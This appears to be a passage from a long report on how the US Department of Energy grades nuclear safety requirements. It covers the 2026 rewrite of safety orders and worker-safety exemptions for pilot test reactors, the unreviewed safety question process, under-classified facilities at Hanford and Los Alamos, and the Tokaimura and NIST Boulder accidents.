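DOE told NPR that it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining safety and security. The copies NPR saw had "Approved" on their covers and no draft markings. DOE made the orders public in February, after NPR filed a Freedom of Information Act request, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

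The changes in wording are better evidence of how protection has changed than the page counts, since an order can lose pages of repetition and remain just as strict. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told NPR that replacing "prohibited" or "must" with "should be" loosens a rule. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chair whom Trump fired in 2025, doubted that the cuts would save time, because the detailed orders had shown contractors how to comply. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, said the old orders had also helped companies comply with other laws. A company that relies on the softer wording about sewers could unknowingly break the Clean Water Act.

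DOE answered that it had removed only unnecessary burdens, and it denied removing any requirement "significant to security". It called the requirement to have an engineer for each safety system an "unnecessary burden" and told NPR that other processes ensured safety.

### The argument over ALARA

DOE removed from the orders the principle of "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which requires operators to keep doses below the legal limit wherever they reasonably can. On 9 January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright initialed a memo ending the principle. DOE officials gave the change "high" urgency for the companies in the pilot programs, according to *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* (Camacho, 2026). NPR found that DOE had been deleting ALARA from the new orders since August 2025.

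Wright's stated reasons were to reduce the burden on nuclear energy and to follow the scientific evidence. Regulators have long assumed that even small doses of radiation carry some risk, and the Trump administration rejects that assumption. The complaint about burden has support outside the administration. Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy from 2022 to 2024 and criticized the secrecy of the rewrite, told NPR that operators had often applied ALARA more strictly than "reasonable" implies, and that it deserved another look.

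Campbell said that without ALARA, companies could build reactors with less concrete shielding and let workers stay longer in radiation areas. Workers would lose an argument they have used for more protection. Undark's *The Nuclear Safety Protections in Federal Crosshairs* (2026) reports that Bradley Clawson, who handled highly radioactive material at Idaho National Laboratory for more than three decades, used the safety standards to argue for respirators and extra shielding. His union, the United Steelworkers, called the changes a "dangerous rewriting of radiation safety rules".

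ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") is itself a form of grading. Operators weigh the cost of lowering a dose against the benefit, so they need not spend large sums to avoid a trivial exposure. If operators were applying ALARA badly, DOE could have told them what counts as reasonable. Without ALARA, only the dose limit remains, and operators need not give a worker at 90 percent of the limit any more attention than a worker at 5 percent.

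The change was only partial, because contractors also had to apply ALARA under Part 835, which DOE can amend only through public rulemaking. This may be why DOE told NPR that "the ALARA standards have not changed". At the end of March 2026, DOE was still deciding how to change its radiation standards, according to a spokesperson's statement published by Undark. The Department of Energy (2026) is also adding expiry dates to some of its rules, but it has left out Part 835 for the same reason as Part 830.

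### Exemptions from the worker safety rule

DOE had to publish its plans for the worker safety rule, Part 851, because it is a regulation. On 21 January 2026 it proposed a new section, 851.46, for contractors working for its Office of Nuclear Energy. They would no longer need DOE's approval for their worker safety programs. They would also no longer have to follow several standards that are now binding, including a respirator standard, parts of a welding standard, and the exposure limits for chemicals and physical stresses published by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH).

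DOE argues that these standards are stricter than OSHA's and make contractors take precautions that private industry would not need. Its best example is the ACGIH limits on cold, which call for warm air jets, heaters or warm plates when people do fine work with bare hands for more than 10 to 20 minutes below 60.8 degrees Fahrenheit. DOE says such temperatures are almost everyday conditions at Idaho National Laboratory and that workers there are used to them. It also objects that the rule names particular editions of standards, so contractors cannot use newer ones. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOE Proposes Changes to Its Worker Safety and Health Regulations* (2026) summarizes DOE's broader argument that the existing requirements were developed around traditional DOE facilities and fit new reactor designs poorly.

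The cold example justifies a much narrower change than DOE proposed. DOE could have exempted Idaho from the cold limit and let contractors use newer editions of the ACGIH limits. Instead it proposed to drop them all, including those for toxic chemicals, although OSHA acknowledges that many of its own chemical limits are outdated. The proposal is also inconsistent. AIHA (2026), the industrial hygienists' association, noted that contractors would no longer need "a structured approach" to worker safety in areas such as construction and industrial hygiene. Yet elsewhere in the proposal, DOE says contractors may choose their own approach only if it covers the areas the structured approach requires.

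DOE had already granted the exemptions. On 5 January, 16 days before the proposal appeared, its acting under secretary approved a variance that let contractors follow the proposed section immediately, according to the Department of Energy's *Request for Variance to 10 CFR 851 Requirements* (2026). It names 12 companies and also covers future ones. An assistant secretary had warned in December that approval "may be perceived by some as circumventing the public comment requirement". The acting under secretary answered that the rule expressly permits variances and had gone through public comment.

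As a condition, DOE's safety office requires the Office of Nuclear Energy to make sure that workers are as safe as they would be under the standards it is setting aside. Contractors that fully meet this condition save little beyond paperwork. If they save money by using fewer respirators, they have to show that the respirators were unnecessary, and the application contains no such evidence. DOE's rules call for an explanation of how workers would stay equally safe. In response, the Office of Nuclear Energy listed nine general benefits, including cost savings and agility, but did not compare exposures before and after the change.

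Public comment could therefore change the final rule but not delay the exemptions. DOE reopened the comment period until 23 March at the request of a large labor group, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Testing Safety Rules Get Extra Comment Time from DOE* (2026). DOE has little reason to hurry the final rule, since the variance lasts until it takes effect.

The new section would also give one official more authority. Today an under secretary decides on variances after hearing from DOE's safety office. Under the proposal, the head of the local DOE office or the official who approves the reactor's safety basis could grant variances, and DOE would have to consult the same official before enforcing the worker safety rule. An official who must get a reactor running by a deadline would then also decide which worker protections the project can do without.

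### What the reactors have done since

DOE met the deadline. The Department of Energy (2026) reported that four reactors had reached criticality, and a fifth followed in August. The dates come from POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) and The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo’s Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations* (2026).

| Reactor and company | Site | First critical in 2026 | Program |
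|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0, Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June | Pilot program |
| Ward 250, Valar Atomics | Utah San Rafael Energy Lab | 18 June | Pilot program |
| Unity, Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June | Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, another DOE initiative |
| Aalo-X Critical Test Reactor, Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July | Pilot program |
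| Groves-1, Oklo | Near Lockhart, Texas | August | Pilot program |

Three of the first four reactors were in the pilot program, the number Trump had asked for, and Aalo met the deadline at 12:20 a.m. on the last day. The program was meant for reactors outside the national laboratories, but only one of the three, Ward 250, was.

The companies still had to produce safety analyses. DOE approved Valar's preliminary analysis in February and its final one on 23 April, and Valar then faced the readiness review, according to POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026). Its reactor went critical eight weeks after the final approval. Last Energy, which is building in Texas, announced on 7 October that DOE had approved its final analysis, and it now faces the readiness review, according to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy’s Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis*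 (2026).

Valar seems to have started building well before DOE approved its preliminary analysis. It had a reactor ready to fly from California to Utah in February, the month of the approval, and its founder said in June that the site had been empty nine months earlier. DOE may have allowed this under its exception for limited early purchases and construction, but if so, it stretched that exception to cover a good part of a reactor.

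There were also few reviewers for the amount of work. NPR reported that in January about 30 DOE experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC were reviewing the 11 designs, or roughly four people per design. Each company also had a "Concierge Team" of officials, reporting directly to the Secretary, to help move its application along. DOE said these teams had no authority over the safety reviewers, but the reviewers would still have known that the Secretary was following each application closely.

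At least three of the first four reactors, including Ward 250 and Aalo-X, went critical at zero power, meaning they produced almost no heat and very little of the fission products that cause most of the harm in a reactor accident. A trouble-free startup at zero power is therefore weak evidence that the rewritten orders are adequate for a reactor running at full power. Better evidence will come from Ward 250, which has since begun raising its power, and from Groves-1, which DOE has cleared for unrestricted operation.

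### Hazard, or mission and deadline

If DOE had graded these requirements by hazard, it would have cut more for smaller and safer reactors and treated equal hazards alike. Some evidence fits grading by hazard. The NRC format that DOE normally accepts for reactor safety analyses was written for commercial power plants, which are much more dangerous than a zero-power test in the Idaho desert. A company testing a 100-kilowatt reactor could reasonably object to following the whole format. But contractors could already make that argument case by case, because Part 830 lets them propose another method for DOE's approval.

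Hazard does not explain the scope of the new rules well. The same orders cover Ward 250, which has an initial power of 100 kilowatts of heat, and Aalo's design for 10 megawatts of electricity, which would need to produce roughly 300 times as much heat. The worker safety exemptions apply to every contractor under the Office of Nuclear Energy, including all of the main contractor's work at Idaho National Laboratory. A welder there would lose protections that still cover welders doing the same job at laboratories under other DOE offices.

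The security order became shorter even though several of the new designs use more highly enriched uranium than ordinary power reactors do, which makes the fuel more attractive to thieves. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told NPR that the shorter order lets companies "write their own ticket". DOE has not explained why this fuel needs fewer detailed requirements.

DOE officials were open about the deadline in their paperwork. They told the acting under secretary that the variance was "necessary to meet the President's objectives" and marked the ALARA change as urgent for the pilot companies. Their legal defense of the variance, however, relied on Congress's instruction to let contractors tailor worker safety rules to the hazards of a particular workplace. A single exemption for 12 companies, with projects ranging from fuel production lines to a sodium-cooled reactor, is not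 tailored to any workplace. The same law also allows flexibility to carry out national security missions efficiently and on time. Citing that provision would have reflected DOE's motive more accurately, but DOE would then have had to argue that a commercial test reactor is a national security mission.

Most of the changes, then, are based on mission and deadlines. They may still fit the graded approach, because Part 830 lists programmatic mission among the factors that contractors weigh. But DOE has no measure of how much safety analysis is worth giving up for a mission, so no one can check the result the way they can check a sum of ratios.

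DOE's safety decisions about a test reactor may also matter after the tests end. In October 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule that lets companies use DOE's authorization of a test reactor to support a commercial license application, according to its *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, feared weaker independent review. The NRC replied that it would still review every application itself and that its safety requirements had not changed, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. NRC reviewers will have to identify which parts of a safety case DOE accepted because the reactor was small, remote or temporary, since a commercial plant may be none of those.

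## Reviewing changes: the step that may not be graded

When DOE approves a nuclear facility's safety basis, it approves the facility as the contractor described it. Workers later replace pumps, rewrite procedures and start experiments, and sometimes discover that the description was wrong. The contractor then uses the unreviewed safety question (USQ) process to decide whether it may handle the matter itself or must ask DOE first. Because section 830.7 bars contractors from grading this process, it has the same steps in an HC-3 storage building as in an HC-2 plutonium plant.

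The unreviewed safety question (USQ) process determines whether a change goes beyond what the Department of Energy (DOE) has approved, not whether the change is safe. DOE's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022) advises contractors to settle safety separately, before the USQ review begins. If the result is positive, DOE has to review the change before the contractor goes ahead.

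### What starts a review

Under section 830.203, reproduced in FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process*, a contractor responsible for an HC-1, HC-2 or HC-3 facility must follow a DOE-approved USQ procedure in four situations:

- It changes the facility, even temporarily, from what the documented safety analysis describes.
- It changes the procedures that the analysis describes.
- It wants to run a test or experiment that the analysis does not describe.
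- It learns that the analysis may be inadequate, for example because a worse accident is possible than any it covers.

DOE interprets "a change to the facility" broadly. Suppose workers reroute a drinking-water pipe so that it passes above the control center for safety-related motors. The pipe may not appear in the safety analysis, but a leak could now disable the motors, so the contractor has to review the change. Ordinary maintenance that restores equipment to its original design does not count as a change, but installing a part that is not equivalent to the old one does.

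An inadequacy can come to light long after DOE approved the analysis. Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state, has buried pipes that carry radioactive waste between tanks. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a contractor found that an old calculation about keeping the pipes from freezing contained several assumptions that were not cautious enough. The errors affected eight pipes, and the contractor's review committee concluded that they raised an unreviewed safety question.

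The information can also come from outside. *Los Alamos Activity Report for Week Ending December 11, 2020* (Plaue and Gutowski, 2020) describes how N3B, the contractor cleaning up old waste at Los Alamos, read a DNFSB technical report on chemical reactions in drums of plutonium-contaminated waste. N3B's safety analysis had not explicitly considered a drum containing incompatible chemicals that had yet to react. N3B declared a potential inadequacy ten weeks after DNFSB issued the report.

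### Screening out trivial changes

The Department of Energy suggests a short screening step to keep trivial changes, such as a replaced light fixture, out of the full process. The contractor asks whether the proposal changes the facility as described in the safety analysis, changes the procedures described there, or involves a test not described there. If all three answers are no, the contractor records the reason and proceeds. The screener mostly compares the proposal with the text, figures and tables of the safety analysis and does not estimate risks.

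Contractors can also use categorical exclusions for types of change, such as those confined to office areas, that DOE has agreed in advance could not foreseeably create a USQ. For simple changes that need a determination, DOE accepts a short checklist completed by an expert, who should have at least a year of safety basis experience at that facility. If the expert has any doubt, the change goes to a standard review.

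If a change is wrongly screened out, nobody asks the more searching questions about it. DOE may not notice the mistake either, because the yearly summary of USQ determinations that contractors send it can leave out changes they screened out or excluded. Contractors have to keep the records, so an inspector could find a bad screening decision, but only by looking for it.

### One new solvent, six questions

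A change that is not screened out needs an unreviewed safety question (USQ) determination. Section 830.3 defines a USQ as a situation in which a known accident or equipment malfunction could become more likely or more harmful, a new type could become possible, or the safety analysis may be inadequate. DOE divides the accident and malfunction criteria into six questions.

Suppose workers in an HC-2 plutonium building clean metal parts inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its walls. They have always used a nonflammable solvent, and the contractor wants to replace it with a flammable alcohol. The amount of plutonium and the sum of ratios stay the same.

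Screening should catch this change if the safety analysis specifies a nonflammable solvent. If the analysis only describes "cleaning", a hurried screener might see no difference. DOE's guide addresses this risk by telling reviewers of a chemical procedure to consider whether a specified chemical has "a new reaction potential". The contractor then works through the six questions.

| Could the change... | Likely answer for the alcohol |
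|---|---|
| make an accident in the analysis more likely? | Yes, if the analysis includes a glovebox fire. A spark now has something to ignite. |
| make the consequences of such an accident worse? | Probably. A larger fire could burn through the gloves and carry more plutonium into the room. |
| make equipment important to safety more likely to malfunction? | Possibly. Alcohol might damage the seals around the glovebox windows. |
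| make the consequences of such a malfunction worse? | Yes. If the ventilation fails, vapor could build up until it can explode. |
| make possible an accident of a type the analysis does not cover? | Yes, if the analysis covers fires but not vapor explosions. |
| make possible a new type of malfunction in equipment important to safety? | Possibly. A filter that the analysis expects to clog could catch fire instead. |

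One yes answer is enough, so the contractor could stop at the first question. It would then send DOE the proposed changes to the safety analysis, with their purpose and technical basis, and keep using the old solvent until DOE approved the new one.

The contractor might try to avoid this by filling the glovebox with nitrogen and arguing that a fire is no more likely than before. DOE's guide rules out that argument if the safety analysis would have to credit the nitrogen as an important safety control. The determination is still positive because the risk would rise without the nitrogen. DOE then checks whether the nitrogen gives enough protection and whether the contractor has made it a binding requirement.

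### How large an increase counts

DOE expects contractors to count an increase in risk only if it is "discernible", which usually means that an accident moves from one broad band of frequency or consequence to the next, such as from "extremely unlikely" to "unlikely". An obvious increase within a band can also count.

This is reasonable for a single change, but 20 small changes could together make an accident much more likely even if each one left it in the same band. Commenters on the 2020 amendments to Part 830 worried about cumulative changes, and DOE replied that it would examine whether more guidance would help. The six questions in its 2022 guide still concern one proposed change at a time. DOE's reviewers also lost an occasion to consider a year's changes together when DOE stopped approving annual updates.

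The amendments also removed the test that counted a change as a USQ if it reduced the "margin of safety". DOE said the test was vague and redundant with the others. Commenters pointed out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had added other criteria when it dropped the same test. DOE answered that NRC uses those criteria for large reactors but not for other nuclear facilities. That answer is fair for a plutonium laboratory but weaker for DOE's own large reactors, which follow the same USQ rule.

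### When the analysis itself is in doubt

A contractor that discovers a possible error in its safety analysis must act before it knows whether the error is real. Section 830.203 requires it to put the facility in a safe condition, notify DOE, make a USQ determination, and send DOE an evaluation of the safety of the situation before lifting any restrictions. In the determination, the contractor treats the condition it found as a proposed change and asks the six questions about it.

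DOE recommends deadlines for this work, and the contractor writes its own into the procedure that DOE approves. The contractor should take no more than seven days to decide whether a potential inadequacy exists and seven more to make the determination. If the determination is positive, it should finish the safety evaluation within 30 days. A contractor that needs to keep operating for longer can ask DOE to approve a temporary justification, which should last no more than 12 months.

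The restrictions can be severe. At Hanford, a contractor found conditions that could make safety equipment more likely to malfunction in a system that removes radioactive cesium from tank waste. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reported that the contractor decided to keep the system out of operation until it had finished the repairs and safety basis changes and DOE had approved lifting the restriction.

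### Why grading would undermine the check

The contractor uses the USQ process to check whether the assumptions behind a facility's category still hold. If the contractor could check them less carefully for HC-3 buildings, an error that made a building look safer than it is would also make the contractor less likely to find the error.

The main objection to reviewing every change is the burden, especially in research, where procedures change often. DOE acknowledges that formal reviews of every change could stifle researchers' creativity. For buildings where one contractor is in charge and others do experiments, it suggests that each experimental group keep its own hazard analysis within the limits of the building's analysis. Researchers then know their limits and can tell early when a new idea would exceed them.

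Screening also reduces the work. It resembles grading, but a contractor screens out a change because it does not affect the approved analysis, regardless of the building's hazard category. DOE comes closer to grading in its advice on possible errors, which says the urgency of an investigation should be "commensurate with the seriousness of the potential inadequacy". This is sensible, since a missing pump needs a faster response than a questionable footnote. But it requires the contractor to judge how serious a problem is before investigating it.

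### No second look below HC-3

A facility that starts below HC-3 has no USQ process and normally no final categorization, so a mistake in the first count may never be caught.

The phosphorus-32 laboratory from the discussion of thresholds shows how this could happen. It is below HC-3 only because its 100 curies are in a water solution, which justified a lower release fraction. If its researchers switch to a flammable solvent and the default release fraction applies again, the threshold falls from 600 curies to 12. The laboratory would then hold about eight times the HC-3 amount, with no more phosphorus than before. In an HC-3 laboratory, the contractor would have to put the new solvent through the USQ process. For this laboratory, DOE only recommends that the contractor check whether the downgrade is still valid.

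In the review that Summers forwarded, DNFSB's staff said it was unclear what such a facility should do when new information casts doubt on its category. They gave two recent examples and said the lack of clear guidance had delayed progress in both.

### Sludge in a Hanford basin

The Liquid Effluent Retention Facility at Hanford stores dilute radioactive waste in covered basins, each with a permitted capacity of 7.8 million gallons. It opened in 1994 as a low-hazard nuclear facility and has been below HC-3 since 1997. The category depended on an analysis in which all the radioactive material was in liquid.

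In 2019, workers found sludge in a basin while preparing to replace its cover. Caleca and Fox (2019) report in *Hanford Activity Report for the Week Ending July 19, 2019* that the contractor's review committee decided the facility might be in the wrong hazard category. The committee declared a potential inadequacy, although the rule did not require this below HC-3, and kept restrictions on operations, with minor changes.

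Caleca and Fox (2020) report in *Hanford Activity Report for the Week Ending March 20, 2020* that the contractor then repeated the categorization and found that the facility exceeded the HC-3 thresholds at the maximum inventory the permits allow. After the contractor adjusted the thresholds with a release fraction for the worst credible accident, the facility was below HC-3 again. The contractor made a negative USQ determination and asked DOE to approve the analysis, but it still expected to need an upgrade to HC-3 before a new Hanford plant for treating low-activity waste started up.

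The facility's documented safety analysis for the upgrade found a low potential for significant radiation doses on or off the site, according to the *Hanford Activity Report for the Week Ending May 14, 2021* (Caleca and Fox, 2021). The facility therefore needed no equipment in DOE's stricter safety grades, but it added a binding control on the waste's radioactivity, toxicity and acidity to protect the assumptions behind the analysis. DOE approved the new safety basis with conditions in 2022 but let the facility keep operating as below HC-3 until DOE authorized the change, according to the *Hanford Activity Report for the Week Ending September 2, 2022* (Caleca, Fox and Meyer, 2022).

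DOE had still not given that authorization in early 2025, five and a half years after the committee met about the sludge. In January 2023 a readiness review had found two problems the contractor had to fix first, including poor discipline in daily operations. The contractor classed both as low priority, and the local DOE office did not press the contractor effectively. DOE's *Independent Assessment of Safety Basis Implementation at the Hanford Site* (2025) describes a facility running on a mixture of HC-3 and older controls. Eleven of the 12 pump controllers the assessors examined were badly rusted. The procedure for filling the basins did not account for a possible error of up to a foot in the level gauges, enough to overfill a basin by more than 500,000 gallons. The assessors concluded that safe operation would "not be ensured" until the contractor fixed or effectively mitigated the problems.

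The original category was probably not a dangerous mistake, since the contractor's later analysis found low consequences. But for more than 20 years it depended on an incorrect statement about the basins' contents, and the error was found because workers were replacing a cover.

### A closed waste plant at Los Alamos

The second example is TA-21-257, a former treatment plant for radioactive liquid waste at Los Alamos, along with disused underground waste pipes nearby. N3B had reason to think that they held more radioactive material than expected. Its USQ procedure applied only to HC-2 and HC-3 facilities, and both were officially below HC-3. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reported that in July 2020 N3B asked DOE for a variance to use the procedure anyway.

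DOE headquarters approved the variance in early August, about four weeks later (Plaue and Gutowski, *Los Alamos Activity Report for Week Ending August 14, 2020*, 2020). N3B declared a potential inadequacy the next day. It recalculated the category, concluded that the plant and pipes contained HC-3 quantities, and paused work there. In April 2021, DOE's local office unconditionally approved N3B's evaluation of the safety of the situation (Plaue and Gutowski, *Los Alamos Activity Report for Week Ending April 9, 2021*, 2021).

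This is the clearer case of under-classification, because the recalculated amount of material was above the HC-3 threshold. Because the process was missing, N3B also waited about four weeks for permission to begin a procedure whose first steps should take an HC-3 facility no more than two weeks. The Hanford committee avoided that wait by declaring an inadequacy on its own initiative, so the outcome depended on how each contractor read its own procedure.

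### Ten recommendations that DNFSB's staff wanted to make binding

The table lists the ten "should" statements, all from DOE's 2018 categorization standard. The right-hand column is inferred from the stage at which each statement applies.

| What a contractor "should" do | Would a binding version reach a facility that starts below HC-3? |
|---|---|
| Have administrative controls that keep a facility below HC-3 | Yes |
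| Support complex arguments for splitting a facility with a final categorization | Yes, if it relies on such an argument |
| Adjust the thresholds when conditions could raise the category | No, only in final categorization |
| Count sealed sources if the building has hazards they were not designed for | Yes |
| Count material in Type B shipping packages on the same condition | Yes |
| Maintain the conditions and assumptions behind the category | Yes |
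| Calculate direct radiation without the reductions meant for inhaled material | No, only in final categorization |
| Consider only certain listed conditions when arguing that a chain reaction is impossible | Yes, if it has enough fissile material |
| Confirm that a downgrade is still valid after a change or new information | No, only if DOE approved a downgrade |
| Use cautious release fractions from DOE's handbook unless it can justify others | No, only in final categorization |

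The duty to maintain the assumptions behind the category would have helped most at Hanford, where the failed assumption was about the form of the waste. But none of the ten would require a contractor at a facility below HC-3 to notify DOE, restrict work or meet a deadline when it finds an error. The staff recognized this and said DOE might need further guidance or requirements for these facilities.

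DOE could not extend the whole USQ process to small laboratories, because its six questions compare a change with a documented safety analysis, and writing one for every laboratory would defeat the purpose of grading. The contractors at Hanford and Los Alamos instead checked new information against the analysis behind the category. DOE could require every contractor to keep a short record of the assumptions in that analysis, check changes against it, and follow the existing steps for a potential inadequacy when an assumption fails.

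## Three cases of small-scale or research work judged low hazard

The contractors at Hanford and Los Alamos found their classification errors before anyone got hurt, but accidents revealed the mistakes at a uranium plant in Tokaimura, Japan, and a federal laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. The third case is a dispute over whether officials should have sent bat coronavirus research funded by a US grant for a stricter review. DOE's hazard categories did not apply to any of these three cases, but in each one someone had to decide in advance how dangerous a small or experimental job could be.

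### A uranium solution in Tokaimura

JCO, a Japanese company, usually handled uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In a separate building it occasionally made small amounts of more highly enriched material. In September 1999 three workers there were preparing a uranium solution enriched to 18.8 percent for Joyo, an experimental reactor.

The main danger was a criticality accident. Uranium-235 dissolved in water can sustain a chain reaction if there is enough of it in a compact vessel, and the higher the enrichment, the less uranium is needed. A tall, thin vessel prevents this because neutrons escape through its sides. JCO's precipitation tank did not have that shape, so safety depended on a rule that workers put no more than 2.4 kilograms of uranium in it at a time.

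According to NRC (2000), a staff review of the accident, the government reviewers who licensed the process saw "no possibility" that a malfunction or other failure could cause a criticality accident. They therefore treated criticality as not credible, but that conclusion held only while workers obeyed the mass limit. DOE's check for a possible chain reaction has a similar weakness, because DOE only loosely defines its exemption for processes where a chain reaction is impossible.

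The reviewers had concentrated on the design of the equipment and looked much less at how people would use it, so they missed a problem described in the Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), the official Japanese account. JCO had to mix each lot of about 40 liters until it was uniform. Each lot contained 14.5 kilograms of uranium, six times the tank's limit, so workers had a practical reason to combine several batches in one large vessel.

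Because the reviewers had ruled out a chain reaction, JCO did not have to install a criticality alarm, and the government left the plant out of its national plan for nuclear disasters. The company did not train its operators in criticality safety. The regulator had not inspected the plant since 1992, when it moved resources to other priorities. After a fire and explosion at another nearby nuclear facility in 1997, the regulator decided that JCO still did not need an inspection because it had reported no incidents, which was weak evidence of safety without inspections to check for them.

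On 30 September the workers poured the seventh batch into the tank. They had dissolved the uranium in a steel bucket instead of the approved dissolution tank and transferred it with a smaller bucket and a funnel. The tank now held about 16.6 kilograms of uranium, almost seven times the limit, and a chain reaction began at about 10:35 a.m. The cooling water around the tank reflected neutrons back into the solution, and the reaction continued for about 20 hours, until JCO employees drained the water.

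One of the three workers received at least 16 gray equivalent (a unit for large doses of mixed radiation) and died that December. A dose of about 4 is often fatal without treatment. A second worker received 6 to 10 and died in April 2000. The Japanese investigators concluded that the radioactive material released did not significantly affect residents' health.

The missing precautions also slowed the response. Officials took a long time to establish that the chain reaction was still going. At 3 p.m. the mayor of Tokaimura, without advice from the national or regional government, recommended that people within 350 meters leave. Until about then, nobody had told workers at a nearby lumber yard to go. At 10:30 p.m. the regional government advised everyone within 10 kilometers, about 310,000 people, to stay indoors.

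The low grade explains the long, confused response better than it explains the start of the chain reaction. EHS Today's *Human Error Causes Japan Nuclear Accident* reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency's mission blamed human error and serious breaches of safety principles. JCO's manufacturing and quality divisions had approved a second procedure without asking the safety division, and company spokesmen said they had not shown it to the regulator because they knew the regulator would reject it. A stricter grade doesn't stop a company from hiding things, but inspectors might have noticed the buckets. With an alarm and an emergency plan, officials could also have understood the accident and moved people sooner.

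The Japanese investigators also criticized JCO for paying too little attention to a small, infrequent job. Being small and infrequent made the job more dangerous in some ways. JCO had not run the process for about three years and had recently laid off a third of its workforce. Two of the three operators had never done the work before, and they may not have known that their usual limits were unsafe at the higher enrichment. The investigators recommended special controls for products made in small amounts on an irregular schedule, whereas grading by size would tend to reduce controls on such work.

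NRC's staff decided that the agency's rules needed no changes. US regulations already required criticality alarms at fuel plants with enough fissile material, and inspectors checked them. But in a letter accompanying the U.S. Department of Energy's *Trip Report of Visit to Tokyo and Tokai-Mura, Japan*, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson told DOE offices that handle fissile material to build the lessons into their safety programs.

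### A quarter of a gram of plutonium in Boulder

In 2007 physicists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, wanted plutonium to test a new gamma-ray detector. Their Boulder site had used radioactive sources before, but not plutonium powder. It needed permission from the NRC, which amended the site's license that April to allow plutonium (except plutonium-238) in "any solid, encapsulated form", up to 15 grams in total and 4 grams per source.

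The license measured the hazard by mass and physical form. NIST's radiation safety committee had discussed the amendment in January and agreed to it without setting controls for particular sources. According to the committee's initial report on the accident (NIST, 2008), its members assumed Boulder's radiation safety officer would tell them if anyone proposed a substantially different kind of source.

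The lead researcher then ordered three reference samples from the New Brunswick Laboratory, part of DOE. Each was a screw-top glass bottle holding about 0.25 grams of plutonium in roughly a drop of powdered salt. A representative of the supplier doubted that such a bottle counted as encapsulated. An NRC licensing official answered that the agency had never defined the word, so what mattered was that the material was solid. This was a defensible reading of the license but a poor way to judge the hazard, because powder from a broken container, unlike a solid lump, can spread through the room and into people's lungs.

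The safety officer told the researcher that the sources were within the license limits and that it was therefore "perfectly okay to purchase them". He worried that an untrained team could open the bottle and suggested sealing the cap, but nobody sealed it. NIST required a hazard review and management approval, recorded on an internal form, before such a purchase. The officer filled in the form on the day the plutonium arrived, and the committee found no sign that any manager had seen it. In its 30-day report to the NRC, NIST acknowledged that it had not done a hazard review and, as a result, had no emergency procedures for a spill.

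The supplier's program coordinator had recommended that the team treat everything inside each bottle's cardboard tube as contaminated and open the tube only in a glovebox. The supplier understood that the researchers would leave the tubes closed, but staff in Boulder took the bottles out and kept them in plastic bags.

Two researchers joined the project the next spring without radiation training or dose badges. On 6 June 2008 one of them and a more experienced colleague took a bottle out of its bag, saw that it contained powder, and carried on. The colleague tapped the bottle gently against a marble table to settle the contents. Three days later the untrained researcher was moving a bottle by hand in front of the detector to find the best position when the bottle broke, probably against the detector or a lead brick.

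He thought the glass had only cracked. He put the source away, washed his hands in the sink, which sent plutonium into the sewer, and went to tell the lead researcher, who then handled the broken bottle. People who had been in the room carried contamination into the corridor on their shoes. NIST's first press release, on 10 June, described a "low-level" sample, but medical tests later found plutonium in the bodies of a few staff, according to *Staff Exposed to Plutonium* (2008).

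All three bottles together held about 0.75 grams of plutonium, well below the 8.4 grams at which a DOE facility entered HC-3 under the 1992 standard, so DOE would not have required a safety basis either. A small total limits how many people an accident can seriously harm, which made the low hazard grade reasonable for the building, but the grade was wrong for the bench work because a small total does little to protect the person holding the bottle.

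The quantity was small partly by luck. The lead researcher and the safety officer had first tried to buy sources about four times as large, including plutonium oxide. The officer approved the purchase because the license covered those sources too, but the supplier was not authorized to ship that much at the time. The committee thought breaking one of the larger sources would probably have caused much worse contamination.

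The investigators mainly concluded that NIST's safety management had failed, and that a casual research culture, which seemed to value results above safety, had made the failure worse. They also criticized their own committee for approving the license change without making sure that new sources would suit Boulder's safety program. NIST itself concluded that its work with hazardous materials had grown without anyone reassessing the risks.

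The failure is more striking because NIST's committee had audited Boulder in 2005 and found that staff were not properly documenting or carrying out the license requirements. The committee recommended a full-time radiation expert and kept the site on a narrow license, which the NRC writes in detail, instead of a broad one that leaves more decisions to the laboratory. NIST hired the expert, but he then became closely involved in helping the researchers find plutonium. After the spill, the NRC identified apparent violations, and NIST agreed to an independent assessment and better training, according to a summary by Good Jobs First, a group that compiles enforcement records.

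### Biosafety levels and risk groups

Researchers who work with viruses and bacteria use two scales. Risk groups rank organisms by the harm they can do, and biosafety levels describe the precautions in the laboratory. Researchers can't grade these organisms by mass, because a few particles can multiply into billions. Anthropic, an AI developer, later modeled its AI safety levels on biosafety levels.

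| Number | Risk group (the organism) | Biosafety level (the laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to make healthy adults ill | Open benches and basic hygiene, such as handwashing |
| 2 | Causes disease that is rarely serious and often treatable | Restricted access, with filtered cabinets for work that creates splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | Causes serious or fatal disease that may be treatable | Two sets of doors, air that flows inward, and all open work in cabinets |
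| 4 | Causes serious or fatal disease that is usually untreatable | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or completely sealed cabinets, in an isolated area |

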